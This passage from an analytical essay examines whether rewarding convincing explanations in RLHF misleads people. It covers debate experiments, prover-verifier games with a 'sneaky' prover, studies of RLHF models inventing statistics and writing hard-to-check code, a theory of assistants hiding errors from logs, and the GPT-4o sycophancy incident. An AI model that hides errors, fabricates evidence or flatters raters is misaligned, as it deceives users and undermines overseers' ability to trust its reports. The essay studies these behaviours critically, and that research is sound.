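This reward is almost purely for approval, and in debate it favoured the truth. The judge was 4 percentage points more accurate after the debaters were trained than before, a small gain but very unlikely to be due to chance. When models were trained in the same way to act as lone consultants, the judge was no more accurate with more skilled models.

Before it was trained as a judge, GPT-4-Turbo agreed with the consultant 72 per cent of the time, although the consultant was wrong in half the sessions. Arnesen and colleagues therefore trained it on human verdicts so that its confidence would better match how often it was right. If a developer uses a model as a rater without such training, the rewards may reflect little more than the rater's tendency to agree.

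They also tested what the judge gains from hearing both sides without rebuttal. In "double consultancy", the judge reads two separate cases, one for each answer, by consultants who never see each other's arguments. This closed most of the accuracy gap between debate and ordinary consultancy, but more skilful consultants still didn't make the judge more accurate.

Double consultancy is a fair model of raters comparing two outputs that give different answers. But when a model is usually accurate, most pairs of outputs give the same answer, and comparing them is like judging two drafts from a single consultant. After training, the user sees only one output, even if the raters saw two.

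The questions in these experiments had settled answers, and debaters could quote from short texts. Michael and colleagues point out that debate might work differently on political or ethical questions, or with judges who already hold strong views. A person with a firm opinion may more easily accept a false claim that agrees with it than a true one that doesn't.

### Explanations written for a weaker checker

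A different approach is to have a weaker model judge whether an explanation is convincing, and to keep training that model on right and wrong examples. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, tried this at OpenAI with school mathematics problems. One model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a much smaller model, the verifier, scored how likely each was to be correct.

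They started from a problem with rewarding a prover only for right answers. The prover became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved each question in several ways and finally became largely unintelligible. People with 45 seconds to check a solution became slower and less accurate as this training went on. So developers who ignore how an explanation reads may end up with answers that people can't check.

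In the main method, training alternated between the two models over several rounds. The verifier first learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones. The prover was then told to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". In both roles it got the highest reward for solutions that convinced the verifier, but these had to be right when it was helpful and wrong when it was sneaky. The verifier's next round of training included the sneaky solutions, so it gradually learned to resist them.

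The helpful prover became more accurate over the rounds, and people became better and faster at judging its solutions. By the end, they judged its solutions as well as they had judged those from before training, and it solved many more problems. It was still less accurate than the prover trained only for correctness, a gap the researchers call a "legibility tax". This part of the evidence is fairly solid because it comes from nearly 16,000 judgements by 75 contractors.

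Sneaky solutions became subtler during training. In a late example, two flatmates have 1,150 square feet to paint, and a gallon of paint covers 400. The solution sets out every step neatly but gives 1,150 divided by 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875. As a result, the flatmates buy four gallons instead of three, and each pays $100 instead of $75. Every step after the division follows correctly. Critics of approval rewards fear roughly this kind of explanation, with a single error and nothing else to make the reader suspicious.

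The mathematics of the method shows why correctness has to be part of the reward. Kirchner and colleagues want the verifier to accept every solution from the helpful prover, which should always be right, and to reject every wrong solution. In the notation used here, A₁ is 1 and A₀ is 0. Let r(v, q) be the prover's reward, where v is the verifier's score and q is 1 if the solution's correctness fits the prover's role and 0 if it doesn't. They prove that, under idealised assumptions, a stable outcome of the game has this property, and the proof requires that

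$$r(v_1, 1) > r(v_2, 0) \quad \text{for any scores } v_1 \text{ and } v_2$$

A helpful prover must get a higher reward for any right solution than for any wrong one, however convincing the wrong one is. Rewarding convincingness alone doesn't guarantee this. If the reward is just the verifier's score v, right and wrong solutions with the same score get the same reward, so r(v, 1) equals r(v, 0).

Kirchner and colleagues also tested rewarding the prover only for the verifier's score, without the helpful and sneaky roles, a setup they compare to ordinary RLHF. In each round, they trained the prover until fewer than 20 per cent of its answers were right, then trained a new verifier on a balanced mixture that included the prover's right and wrong solutions.

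Verifiers generally became harder to fool over successive rounds, so the prover needed more training before its accuracy collapsed. Larger verifiers, up to a hundredth of the prover's size, needed fewer rounds before the prover could no longer exploit them within 8,000 steps, and they let it reach a higher peak accuracy. But against verifiers that were still weak, the prover learned to give wrong answers that scored well. Training a model to be convincing can therefore make it less accurate on problems it started out fairly good at.

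The verifiers improved because the researchers knew the right answer to every problem and could label the wrong solutions that the verifiers had accepted. In ordinary approval training, raters can't correct the reward model in this way unless they notice the errors themselves. The experiment may therefore understate the risk of rewarding convincingness, although real developers usually stop training long before accuracy falls to 20 per cent.

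The effect of this training on human readers is less clear. People were no better or worse at judging solutions from later rounds, but the researchers say this result came from a pilot study with design flaws. Only ten people took part, and they saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue could have hidden a real change. The finding that people became worse at spotting errors in sneaky solutions comes from the same pilot, so it is less reliable than the result for the helpful prover, which came from outside the pilot.

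The break-even formula treats model accuracy as fixed, so it leaves out the effect of the collapse in accuracy. In the earlier example, where the model was right 90 per cent of the time, more convincing explanations raised users' accuracy by 1.2 points. If those users now accept 90 per cent of right answers and 70 per cent of wrong ones, they are right 96 per cent of the time when the model is right and 12 per cent of the time when it is wrong. Each point of accuracy the model loses therefore lowers theirs by 0.84 of a point. If the training that made the explanations more convincing also lowered the model's accuracy from 90 to about 88.5 per cent, the whole gain would disappear.

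## What changes as models become more accurate

Approval training can lower a model's accuracy, as in the previous example, but developers also train for correctness, and newer models tend to make fewer mistakes. This makes it look safer to reward convincing explanations, because people have fewer wrong answers to accept. The loss in the break-even formula is proportional to the error rate, 1 − p, so it shrinks by four fifths when accuracy rises from 90 to 98 per cent.

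The table reuses the invented figures from earlier. They assume that persuasion raises acceptance of right answers by 5 percentage points and of wrong answers by 15, and that users' fallback accuracy is 60 per cent when the model is right and 40 per cent when it is wrong.

| Model accuracy | Gain on right answers | Loss on wrong answers | Net change in users' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.40 points | 1.80 points | −0.40 points |
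| 90% | 1.80 points | 0.60 points | +1.20 points |
| 98% | 1.96 points | 0.12 points | +1.84 points |

When a model is right 98 per cent of the time, persuasion would have to increase acceptance of wrong answers by more than 49 times as much as acceptance of right ones to do net harm. If nothing else changed with accuracy, this would nearly be enough to show that rewarding convincing explanations is harmless. But accuracy also affects what raters can teach the model, how many right answers users still reject, and how carefully they read.

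### What raters have left to compare

The earlier example of a rater comparing two outputs, from a model that is right 90 per cent of the time, extends to any accuracy p. If errors are independent, both outputs are right with probability p² and both are wrong with probability (1 − p)². The remaining case can happen in two ways, since either output can be the right one, so

$$P(\text{exactly one right}) = p(1-p) + (1-p)p = 2p(1-p)$$

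| Model accuracy | Both right | Exactly one right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 49% | 42% | 9% |
| 90% | 81% | 18% | 1% |
| 98% | 96.0% | 3.9% | 0.04% |

A rater's choice between two answers can teach the model which is right only when exactly one is right. That happens in 42 of every 100 comparisons when the model is 70 per cent accurate, and in about four when it is 98 per cent accurate. In the rest, the rater chooses based on completeness, clarity, tone and whatever else makes one answer more appealing.

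Errors aren't really independent, so the true share is lower still. If q is the model's chance of answering a particular question correctly, and q varies from question to question around an average of p, then the share is

$$2p(1-p) - 2\,\text{Var}(q)$$

A model that always gets 80 per cent of questions right and has an even chance on the rest is 90 per cent accurate overall. If it answers each question twice, exactly one of the two answers is right for 10 per cent of questions. This would be 18 per cent if the model were equally likely to be wrong on every question.

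Higher accuracy also reduces how much reward a model can gain by correcting its errors. Suppose a reward model scores a right answer one point higher than a wrong one, and a polished output half a point higher than a plain one. A model that is right 70 per cent of the time could raise its average score by 0.3 points by eliminating its errors. At 98 per cent it could gain only 0.02 points that way, but still up to half a point by polishing everything it writes.

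Defenders of approval rewards can reply that choosing the clearer of two right answers does no harm. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether to take paracetamol with food, and both possible answers say that it makes no difference, but one adds "I think" and suggests asking a pharmacist. If the rater prefers the answer without these additions, the person who asked is no worse off.

But the reward model also applies this preference for unhedged answers to questions like the one about the sachet, where a hedge would have been a useful warning. To hedge only when an answer is doubtful, a model needs training that distinguishes doubtful answers from safe ones, because comparing two right answers only trains it to stop hedging.

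This objection also weakens as models become more accurate, because a larger share of their hedged answers are right. Suppose a model hedges on 10 per cent of its right answers and 40 per cent of its wrong ones. If the model is right 70 per cent of the time, 37 per cent of its hedged answers are right. That share rises to 69 per cent at 90 per cent accuracy and 92 per cent at 98 per cent accuracy. By the earlier test for deleting a cue, readers with the fallback accuracies in the first table would gain from losing these hedges at 90 per cent accuracy, but readers who would check a good source should want to keep them even at 98 per cent.

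### Users who already accept most right answers

Persuasion can raise acceptance of right answers only while people still reject some of them. If users already accept 95 per cent of right answers, better explanations can add at most 5 percentage points. Users usually reject a larger share of wrong answers, so further persuasion increasingly raises acceptance of wrong answers rather than right ones.

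The next table is for a reader with a sensitivity of 1.5, the same as the judge in the previous section. Her criterion drops by half a unit from each row to the next, and the last column is for questions with two options.

| Criterion | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Model accuracy needed for the push to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to −0.5 | 77% to 89% | 23% to 40% | 59% |
| −0.5 to −1 | 89% to 96% | 40% to 60% | 75% |
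| −1 to −1.5 | 96% to 98.8% | 60% to 77% | 86% |
| −1.5 to −2 | 98.8% to 99.7% | 77% to 89% | 93% |

All four pushes would be justified if the model were right 98 per cent of the time, but the first would raise the reader's accuracy by 11.5 points and the last by only 0.7. The benefit of persuading users therefore depends heavily on how much they already trust the model.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that measure this trust. Participants answered 30 two-option questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser, usually a language model. The researchers prompted the model to argue for an assigned answer and allowed it to lie. Over the first four conversations, it built a record of being always right, always wrong or, in some experiments, right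 half the time. On the fifth question, it always disagreed with the participant.

People's trust in the model started high, and they mostly lost it when they learned that the model had been wrong. The researchers had expected people to start out wary and become more trusting. In the fourth experiment, which used GPT-5, participants who disagreed with the model on the first question switched to its answer 83 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent when the adviser was another person. After the researchers had confirmed four right answers from GPT-5, the figure was 90 per cent, not a significant rise. However, GPT-5 had argued for the truth more often on the first question than on the last, and an exploratory comparison that adjusted for this found a rise from 74 to 90 per cent.

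In the second experiment, the last question was the one each participant felt least sure about, and participants did not learn whether the model had been right. The model persuaded them about 89 per cent of the time, whatever its record of accuracy, and about as often when its answer was false. Because persuasion was already so high and hardly depended on whether the answer was true, participants could do only about as well as the model.

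There was much more room for persuasion in the third experiment. Some participants saw only a one-line message stating the model's answer, while others could discuss the question with the model. On the first four questions, which people had mostly answered confidently, participants who received no feedback and disagreed with the one-line message adopted its answer 25 per cent of the time when it was right and 32 per cent when it was wrong. With discussion, the figures were 81 and 48 per cent. Conversation therefore added 56 percentage points to acceptance of right answers and 16 to acceptance of wrong ones, which would help users on two-option questions if the model were right more than 22 per cent of the time.

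This is strong evidence for letting a model explain itself, although the analysis was exploratory and participants could steer the conversation that produced the explanations. The model may have had such an advantage when it argued for the truth because some participants had firm grounds for disagreeing with a false claim. That advantage disappeared where people were unsure. The ceiling is therefore close for questions on which users have no view, and far away for those on which they are confident and mistaken.

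### When errors become rare

The ceiling calculation assumed that the reader keeps looking for errors with the same care. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh cast doubt on this in 1993, when they reported the first experimental evidence of what they called complacency. After about 20 minutes, people overseeing an automated system of constant reliability detected substantially fewer of its failures than people whose system varied in reliability. When monitoring was their only task, participants detected failures very efficiently and the difference disappeared.

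A user who asks a chatbot something in the middle of other work is in the first situation. But the experiment compared steady with variable reliability, not high with low, so it only indirectly supports the idea that better models make users careless. Later research on automation describes a broader trade-off, in which automating more of a task improves people's performance while the machine works but worsens it when the machine fails. Jamieson and Skraaning have questioned the ranking method behind an influential synthesis of that research.

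Searching for rare objects is a closer comparison, because an accurate model's mistakes are also rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites the classic finding by Wolfe and colleagues that people missed 7 per cent of targets when 50 per cent of images contained one, but 30 per cent when 1 per cent of images did.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence before reporting one, a shift in the criterion of about 1.8 standard deviations. Their sensitivity did not change significantly. If the same holds for a model's answers, readers would see the signs of an error as well as before but would need stronger signs to reject the answer. Smaller studies tended to report bigger shifts, so publication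 bias may have inflated the average.

Some of this shift is sensible. If only two answers in 100 are wrong, a reader who treats every oddity as an error will reject many right answers, and under the formula for the best criterion she should accept more as accuracy rises. The shift may also reflect inattention, which isn't sensible in the same way. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people searching for targets that appeared in either 10 or 50 per cent of trials, and attributed most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. The two accounts are compatible, because someone who stops concentrating and answers "nothing there" by default will miss more targets and also raise fewer false alarms, which looks like a change of criterion.

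Feedback also matters here. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, probably because they kept getting confirmation that there had been nothing to find. The third experiment by Jones and colleagues suggests the same for AI advice. For its last question, the experiment used the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95 per cent on average, and the model argued for the wrong answer. Among people who had received feedback, 67 per cent gave up their right answer if the model had been right four times, and 21 per cent did if it had been wrong four times. Without feedback the figures were 38 and 48 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance.

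Each of those four figures comes from only about 50 people, but they suggest that feedback makes people more vulnerable to an accurate model's first error while protecting them well from a bad model. Most chatbot users get little feedback, so they may become less complacent than people who get it, but still fail to notice when a model is weak on their subject.

Other recent studies of AI users show how little people check once an assistant has proved useful. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), an assistant helped people answer questions about videos. For one group, the researchers secretly replaced it with a deceptive one in the last round. When participants hadn't watched the relevant part of the video, their accuracy fell to around 20 per cent, although the right answer was in the video. Checking doesn't always help, either. In *The Decision to Verify*,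 87 per cent of participants used at least one fact-checking tool, but many still relied too much on the chatbot, and opening more outside pages did not predict better accuracy.

Explanations may themselves make an assistant seem more reliable. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared ways of helping people check AI answers against a source document. People who also saw a language model's explanation relied on the AI more than people who had only the document, and were worse at detecting its errors. People who saw retrieved passages from the document relied on the AI less. Both kinds of help saved time without lowering overall accuracy. The paper suggests a loop in which people who accept more answers conclude that the AI must be accurate, and so examine the next answers less critically. They would become complacent even if the model did not improve. In an experiment with 2,784 participants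 described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people with favourable attitudes towards AI were also less likely to correct its mistakes.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people as they reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects in 2025. Between the first and last tenth of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9 to 42.4 per cent, while comments on particular lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. In the same projects, the approval rate for code written by people fell from 37.8 per cent in January to 29.1 per cent in June, so reviewers hadn't become more lenient about everything.

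Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation. They argue that reviewers with well-founded trust would have kept inspecting just as closely. The comments are weak evidence for this, because reviewers have less to comment on when code is better, and the study did not measure code quality. Stronger evidence is that approval rose with the number of reviews a person had done and hardly at all with the date. Better agents should have raised approval among new and experienced reviewers alike. However, each person's experience grew as the months passed, so the two effects are hard to separate. Review of AI code has also not become lax everywhere. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) cites research in which many submissions by AI agents received no human review, but also research in which people put AI code through more rounds of review than code written by people.

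Raters may become complacent in the same way as users. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed data from students who classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or healthy. When 10 per cent of the cells were cancerous, the students missed an average of 51.1 per cent of the cancerous ones. Taking the majority verdict of seven students slightly raised the miss rate, because a majority vote corrects individual errors only if each person is more likely to be right than wrong.

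If raters missed errors at that rate, they would approve about half of the wrong answers from a model that was right 90 per cent of the time. This applies most directly to raters who mark one output at a time as good or bad. A rater comparing two outputs has to choose one, so reluctance to report errors matters less, although she may still stop looking for them. In a later experiment on a medical labelling platform, Epping and colleagues reduced misses by making half of the practice images cancerous, compared with only a fifth of the images that needed labels. Developers could similarly mix known errors into what raters see.

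None of this makes a more accurate model worse for its users. Suppose a model's accuracy improves from 90 to 98 per cent, and its good record leads users to accept 67 per cent of its wrong answers instead of 38 per cent, as in the third experiment by Jones and colleagues. Users then accept 1.3 wrong answers per hundred questions, down from 3.8. Even if they accepted every wrong answer, the number would fall to 2. They could accept more wrong answers than before only if they had previously caught more than four fifths of them.

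A reader who accepts nearly everything a model says already accepts almost all of its right answers, so there is less reason to make its explanations more persuasive. She has also stopped looking for errors and will notice only those that catch her eye. Removing a glaring contradiction may therefore harm her more than it harms a suspicious reader, but removing subtler cues may harm her less, since she may have overlooked them anyway.

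### Usually right about what?

A model's accuracy depends on the questions, so a model can be usually right overall but not on the questions where people most need help. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 low-confidence questions, of which the AI model had answered only 46 (38 per cent) correctly. Because the researchers selected the questions for low confidence, this figure is not a good estimate of the model's average accuracy.

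Models' accuracy on the questions people actually ask could rise more slowly than their accuracy on a fixed test. Jones and colleagues point out that people mostly consult language models about things they don't already know. Those things include recent events and specialist matters, where models are more likely to be wrong, and people may ask harder questions as models improve. Accuracy also falls when people leave out important details, as in the medical trial by Bean and colleagues.

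However, a hard question is not always dangerous, because people may also get it wrong without the model. On the same 122 questions, participants who saw the model's outputs were more accurate than unaided participants by 17.4 points where the model was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller difference could be chance. The average gain over all 122 questions was about 10 points, even though the model was wrong on most of them. Participants adopted its wrong answers more often than not, but many of them would probably have been wrong anyway.

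The risk is greatest where the model is weak and the user has another good way to find the answer. Recent events are a likely example, because a model may not know about them and a news search will often answer the question. The next table gives invented figures for a model that is right 95 per cent of the time overall on a mix of routine questions and questions about recent events.

| | Routine questions | Recent events |
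|---|---|---|
| Share of questions | 95% | 5% |
| Model accuracy | 98% | 38% |
| Acceptance of right answers rises by | 1 point | 5 points |
| Acceptance of wrong answers rises by | 15 points | 15 points |
| Fallback accuracy when the model is right | 60% | 90% |
| Fallback accuracy when the model is wrong | 40% | 90% |
| Net change in users' accuracy | +0.3 points | −8.2 points |

Persuasion helps users little on routine questions, where they already accept nearly all the right answers. On recent events, it stops many of them from searching for answers they would have found. Across all questions, their accuracy falls by about 0.15 points. Using the same formula with 95 per cent accuracy and the first table's figures for every question would have given a predicted gain of 1.6 points.

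## How much the raters can check

Raters, like models, find recent events and specialist matters hard. A rater comparing two answers about a tenancy law that changed last week may not have heard of the change, so she will probably pick the answer that reads better. An approval reward can't steer the model towards the truth here, because the rater doesn't know which answer is true.

Suppose raters can verify a share k of the outputs they see, and give those one point if the answer is right and nothing if it is wrong. They score the rest from 0 to 1 by how convincing the explanation is. Let s₁ be the average score for explanations of right answers, and s₀ the average for wrong ones. A model that switches from a wrong answer to a right one then gains, on average,

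$$k + (1 - k)(s_1 - s_0)$$

If raters verify every output, switching from the wrong answer to the right one raises the reward by a full point. If they verify none, the switch changes the reward by only s₁ − s₀, which is negative when the wrong answer has the more convincing explanation. If they verify a fraction k of outputs, the wrong answer earns more whenever s₀ − s₁ is greater than k/(1 − k). When raters can verify one output in five, the wrong answer needs a lead of more than a quarter of a point, and when they can verify half, no lead is big enough.

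Moderate checking therefore looks sufficient, but only if the model can find the right answer. Otherwise, the model can raise its reward only by making its explanations more convincing, which works on every output that raters can't verify. It may also learn to write in ways that are harder to check, which lowers k.

### An experiment with hurried judges

Wen and colleagues tested how weak checking during training affects people's judgement afterwards. They chose two tasks with known right answers so that they could compare what people approved with what was correct. In one, a model answered a two-option question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,700 words) and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a puzzle, and the program counted as correct only if it passed every test, with an average of 34 tests per puzzle.

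The researchers started from small open models, Llama 2 for reading and DeepSeek-Coder for programming, and first trained them on examples of each task. For reading, they then ran RLHF with two reward models. The task-specific one was trained on people's judgments of answers and arguments about such passages. The general one was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two models and choose the better reply. For programming, they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests, as described earlier.

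People judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which. For the reading task, 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per question and could see the passage. For the programming task, ten computer science or electronic engineering students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. An output counted as approved if the judge was more than 50 per cent confident in it.

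| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Judges' error rate | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |
| Right answers accepted (estimate) | −10 points | +2 points | no change |
| Wrong answers accepted (estimate) | +22 points | +17 points | +22 points |

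Approval rose in all three settings, but correctness barely changed. After RLHF with the task-specific reward, judges were wrong more than half the time, although saying "unsure" about a right answer counted as an error.

The last two rows are calculated from the first two. If approval rises by g and the error rate by e while model accuracy p stays the same, the changes in acceptance of right answers (a) and wrong answers (b) are

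$$a = \frac{g - e}{2p} \qquad\qquad b = \frac{g + e}{2(1 - p)}$$

The models were right about half the time on reading and about a third of the time on programming. These estimates are rough, and they differ from the rises in the false positive rate partly because Wen and colleagues calculated that rate only on questions that both versions got wrong. But nearly all the extra approval seems to have gone to wrong answers, whereas in most of the experiments described earlier, explanations raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. With the general reward, the break-even accuracy on two-option questions would be about 89 per cent. In the other two settings, acceptance of right answers didn't rise, so no level of accuracy would produce a gain.

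Carelessness doesn't explain the result. The readers used their full three minutes before and after, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds against 540). The error rate rose for 71 to 90 per cent of the judges, depending on the setting.

The judges' comments give a better idea of the cause. The reading model invented evidence both before and after RLHF, but before RLHF the evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant to the answer. On a question about redirecting funds to open-access journals, the trained model defended the wrong option with made-up economic statistics, and a judge wrote, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct." Judges also noticed that the model's arguments before RLHF sometimes switched from defending one option to defending the other, whereas after RLHF they stuck to one side.

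On the programming task, wrong programs written before RLHF typically failed the first test a judge tried. Those written afterwards could pass all three to five of the judge's tests and still be wrong, so k in the formula had fallen. In one pair, the earlier program passed 58.3 per cent of the full set of tests and the later one only 26.8 per cent, but the judges caught only the earlier one. They could find its faulty part because the code was clearly divided. The later program's nested loops were hard to follow, so they relied on tests, which it passed.

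Wen and colleagues also trained the models with a correctness reward, which for programming meant passing every test. Correctness rose, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had under the weaker rewards. The programmers became more confident and better calibrated. But the readers often chose "unsure", because the training had not improved the arguments. Rewarding correctness can thus leave people unable to recognise right answers, the problem that defenders of persuasion want to solve.

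### What the model and its reward could not see

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, agree that optimising for human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people, but doubt that the original experiment shows how strong that incentive is in ordinary training. While re-running its code to build on the experiment, they found that their trained models chose the same letter, either A or B, about 98 per cent of the time.

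The cause seems to have been missing text. During training, the code cut each passage off after 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check the shortened passages, and it rated 86 to 88 per cent of them as lacking enough information to answer the questions. The reward models received only the question, the two options and the model's response, without the passage. In most cases, then, the model lacked the information to work out the answer and the reward model lacked the information to check it, so k was close to zero and the model could learn almost nothing except how to argue more convincingly.

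They then gave the full passage to both the model and the general reward model. They replaced Llama 2, which can't take in such long texts, with Llama 3.1, and asked the model to reason before answering. Reward and accuracy now rose together. Accuracy went from 49 to 72 per cent, whereas in the original experiment it had ended at about 50.

A further experiment separated the effect of the missing text from the other changes by bringing back the shortened passages and the uninformed reward model while keeping the newer model and its instructions. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement came from restoring the missing text. But reward hacking, which the paper defines as reward rising while accuracy falls, no longer appeared. The original fall in accuracy may therefore have depended on the older model or its instructions. The definition also excludes a model that stays at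 chance while learning to argue better, which is closer to what Wen and colleagues reported.

The re-examination corrected only one of the three settings and involved no new human judges. The corrected model is still wrong 28 per cent of the time, and nobody has measured how convincing it is in those cases. If RLHF still raised the false positive rate from 46.7 to 70.2 per cent, people would accept about 20 wrong answers in every hundred questions, down from 24, because there would be fewer wrong answers to accept.

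The programming result is harder to dismiss, because the training cut off only about a third of the problem descriptions. But it also limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that people found hard to follow. Chandna and colleagues did not re-run this training, so they can't say how much of the effect comes from these limits.

Wen and colleagues reply that they built the flaws into the reward deliberately, because real raters can't read everything either. A person with a few minutes per answer can't check a long article, and smaller companies may still have to shorten texts in training. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper never mentions these flaws. An appendix does leave the passage out of its list of the reward models' inputs. But it also leaves the passage out of the answering model's inputs, though that model saw part of it, so a reader could hardly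 have worked out what each model saw.

The reply's point about the raters is fair. An average passage takes 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute, and the judges had three. But a person in a hurry can search the passage for the names in the question, whereas the reward model had no text to search. The reply also doesn't justify shortening the passage for the model that answers. A chatbot asked about a long contract has usually read all of it, even if the rater hasn't.

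The two teams together tested only two of the four possible combinations:

| | Reward model sees the whole passage | Reward model sees none of it |
|---|---|---|
| **Model sees the whole passage** | Accuracy rises from 49% to 72% | Not tested |
| **Model sees a tenth of it** | Not tested | Accuracy stays near chance; in the original setting, people accept more wrong answers |

The top right cell matters most for a capable model whose raters are short of time. The closest evidence comes from experiments discussed earlier. Skilled consultants who could read the story did not make judges more accurate, although researchers had told them which answer to defend. In the prover-verifier experiment, a model that could solve the mathematics problems still drifted towards wrong answers when its only reward was a weak verifier's score.

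The dispute therefore supports a narrower conclusion than either title suggests. Training against a reward that can't check the answer can make wrong answers more convincing to people, but the same training can improve accuracy if the reward is given the means to check. How often real developers are in each situation is a separate question. In *Position*, which Fluri co-wrote, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue that many studies of this kind need stronger evidence before people base critical safety decisions on them.

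### When the rater sees only part of the work

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse the untested case mathematically. In their theory, the model knows everything that happened and the rater sees only a record of it. Each course of action has a true value G. The rater works out from the record what probably happened and rewards the value she expects, G_obs. The theory defines two kinds of error:

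$$E^+ = \max(0,\; G_{obs} - G) \qquad\qquad E^- = \max(0,\; G - G_{obs})$$

E⁺ is how much the rater overestimates the work, and E⁻ is how much she underestimates it. A model shows *deceptive inflation* if it makes her overestimate more on average than the best possible behaviour would, and so looks better to her. It shows *overjustification* if it makes her underestimate less than the best possible behaviour would, but does worse work as a result.

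Lang and colleagues prove that if training on such a rater's approval leads to behaviour that isn't the best, and the best behaviour doesn't look best to her, the model must show at least one of the two. The proof assumes that the same events always leave the same record. The learned behaviour looks better to the rater than the best behaviour does but is worth less, so the gap between how good it looks and how good it is must be wider. That gap is E⁺ − E⁻, so it can widen only if she overestimates more or underestimates less.

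In the paper's main example, an AI assistant has to install a graphics driver and then CUDA, a software package that needs the driver. The rater sees only the log. Installing the driver alone is worth 1, and installing both is worth 11. If the CUDA installation fails and the log shows the error, the outcome is worth −4. The assistant can also suppress error messages. Suppose a hidden failure is worth −5, slightly less than a visible one.

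A log that doesn't mention CUDA could mean that the assistant hid a failure or that it never tried to install CUDA. If the rater thinks the chance of a hidden failure is h, she values that log at

$$h \times (-5) + (1 - h) \times 1 = 1 - 6h$$

The rater gives a visible failure −4, so hiding the failure earns more as long as h is less than 5/6 (about 83 per cent). A rater can therefore think that a silent log probably conceals a failure and still reward it more than an honest error message. The averages below assume that h is 50 per cent and that the CUDA installation works half the time.

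| What the assistant does | True value | Value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Attempts CUDA and hides any error | 3.0 | 4.5 |

An error message in a log, like an error cue in an explanation, alerts a rater to a possible mistake. Output A on the cold-and-flu sachet doesn't mention ingredients, so a rater in a hurry assumes there is nothing to worry about.

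Replacing the numbers with the harm each kind of error does gives a rule that applies to explanations too. Hiding an error earns a higher reward if the rater's suspicion is lower than the harm of a visible error divided by the harm of a hidden one. The better a model's record, the less reason a rater has to distrust an answer because it reads smoothly. If she knows that a model is right 90 per cent of the time, she should suspect a clean-looking answer no more than about 10 per cent of the time. Hiding errors would then be rewarded unless she thought a hidden error at least ten times as bad as a visible one.

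Making raters more suspicious can also make the assistant behave worse. Suppose the CUDA installation works only one time in ten. The assistant should then install the driver and stop, which is worth 1, because attempting CUDA is worth −2.5 on average. But a rater who is 90 per cent sure that a silent log hides a failure values that log at −4.4, so training teaches the assistant to make a pointless attempt, with full logging, to show that it isn't hiding a failure. A chatbot may similarly learn to fill its answers with steps and sources that nobody needs.

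In theory, a rater who knew exactly how the model behaves and reasoned perfectly would be right on average, despite what she can't see. For example, if the assistant always tries to install CUDA and hides the errors, a silent log always means failure. But raters who see only the logs can't learn that the assistant behaves this way.

Lang and colleagues also tried telling the training algorithm what the rater can't see. They tested this in four small simulated cases where ordinary training chose the wrong behaviour. It produced the right behaviour in three, though they acknowledge that one of those was luck. The method didn't always work, because a rater's choices can't show how she would value two outcomes that look identical to her. It also requires developers to know what raters believe about the parts they can't see, which is hard to find out. These were toy problems with an idealised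 rater, but real raters are unlikely to be more consistent.

### Paid raters and pleased users

A developer can give paid raters more time, the source text or a pharmacist's training, and can test them and drop the bad ones. Wen and colleagues paid their readers twice as much for a correct judgement as for a wrong one, and dropped ten of the 45 they first hired, mostly for low accuracy or for agreeing with the model without checking. The readers still accepted more wrong answers after RLHF, so careful hiring doesn't make up for too little time.

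Users rate answers to their own questions, which they often asked because they didn't know the answer. They sometimes know things that no other rater does, such as whether the program ran or whether the advice suited their circumstances. OpenAI finds that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But a user can click thumbs-up before acting on an answer, as the woman with the cold might well do for Output A.

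Users' approval can also mislead a developer, as it did with OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025. The company added a signal from users' clicks alongside changes to the model's memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. Before the launch, its tests on fixed sets of questions generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said that it "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' reactions and completed the rollout on 25 April.

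The new version of GPT‑4o flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. In its first public account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a fuller account, it admitted that its launch process had no test for sycophancy, meaning excessive eagerness to please.

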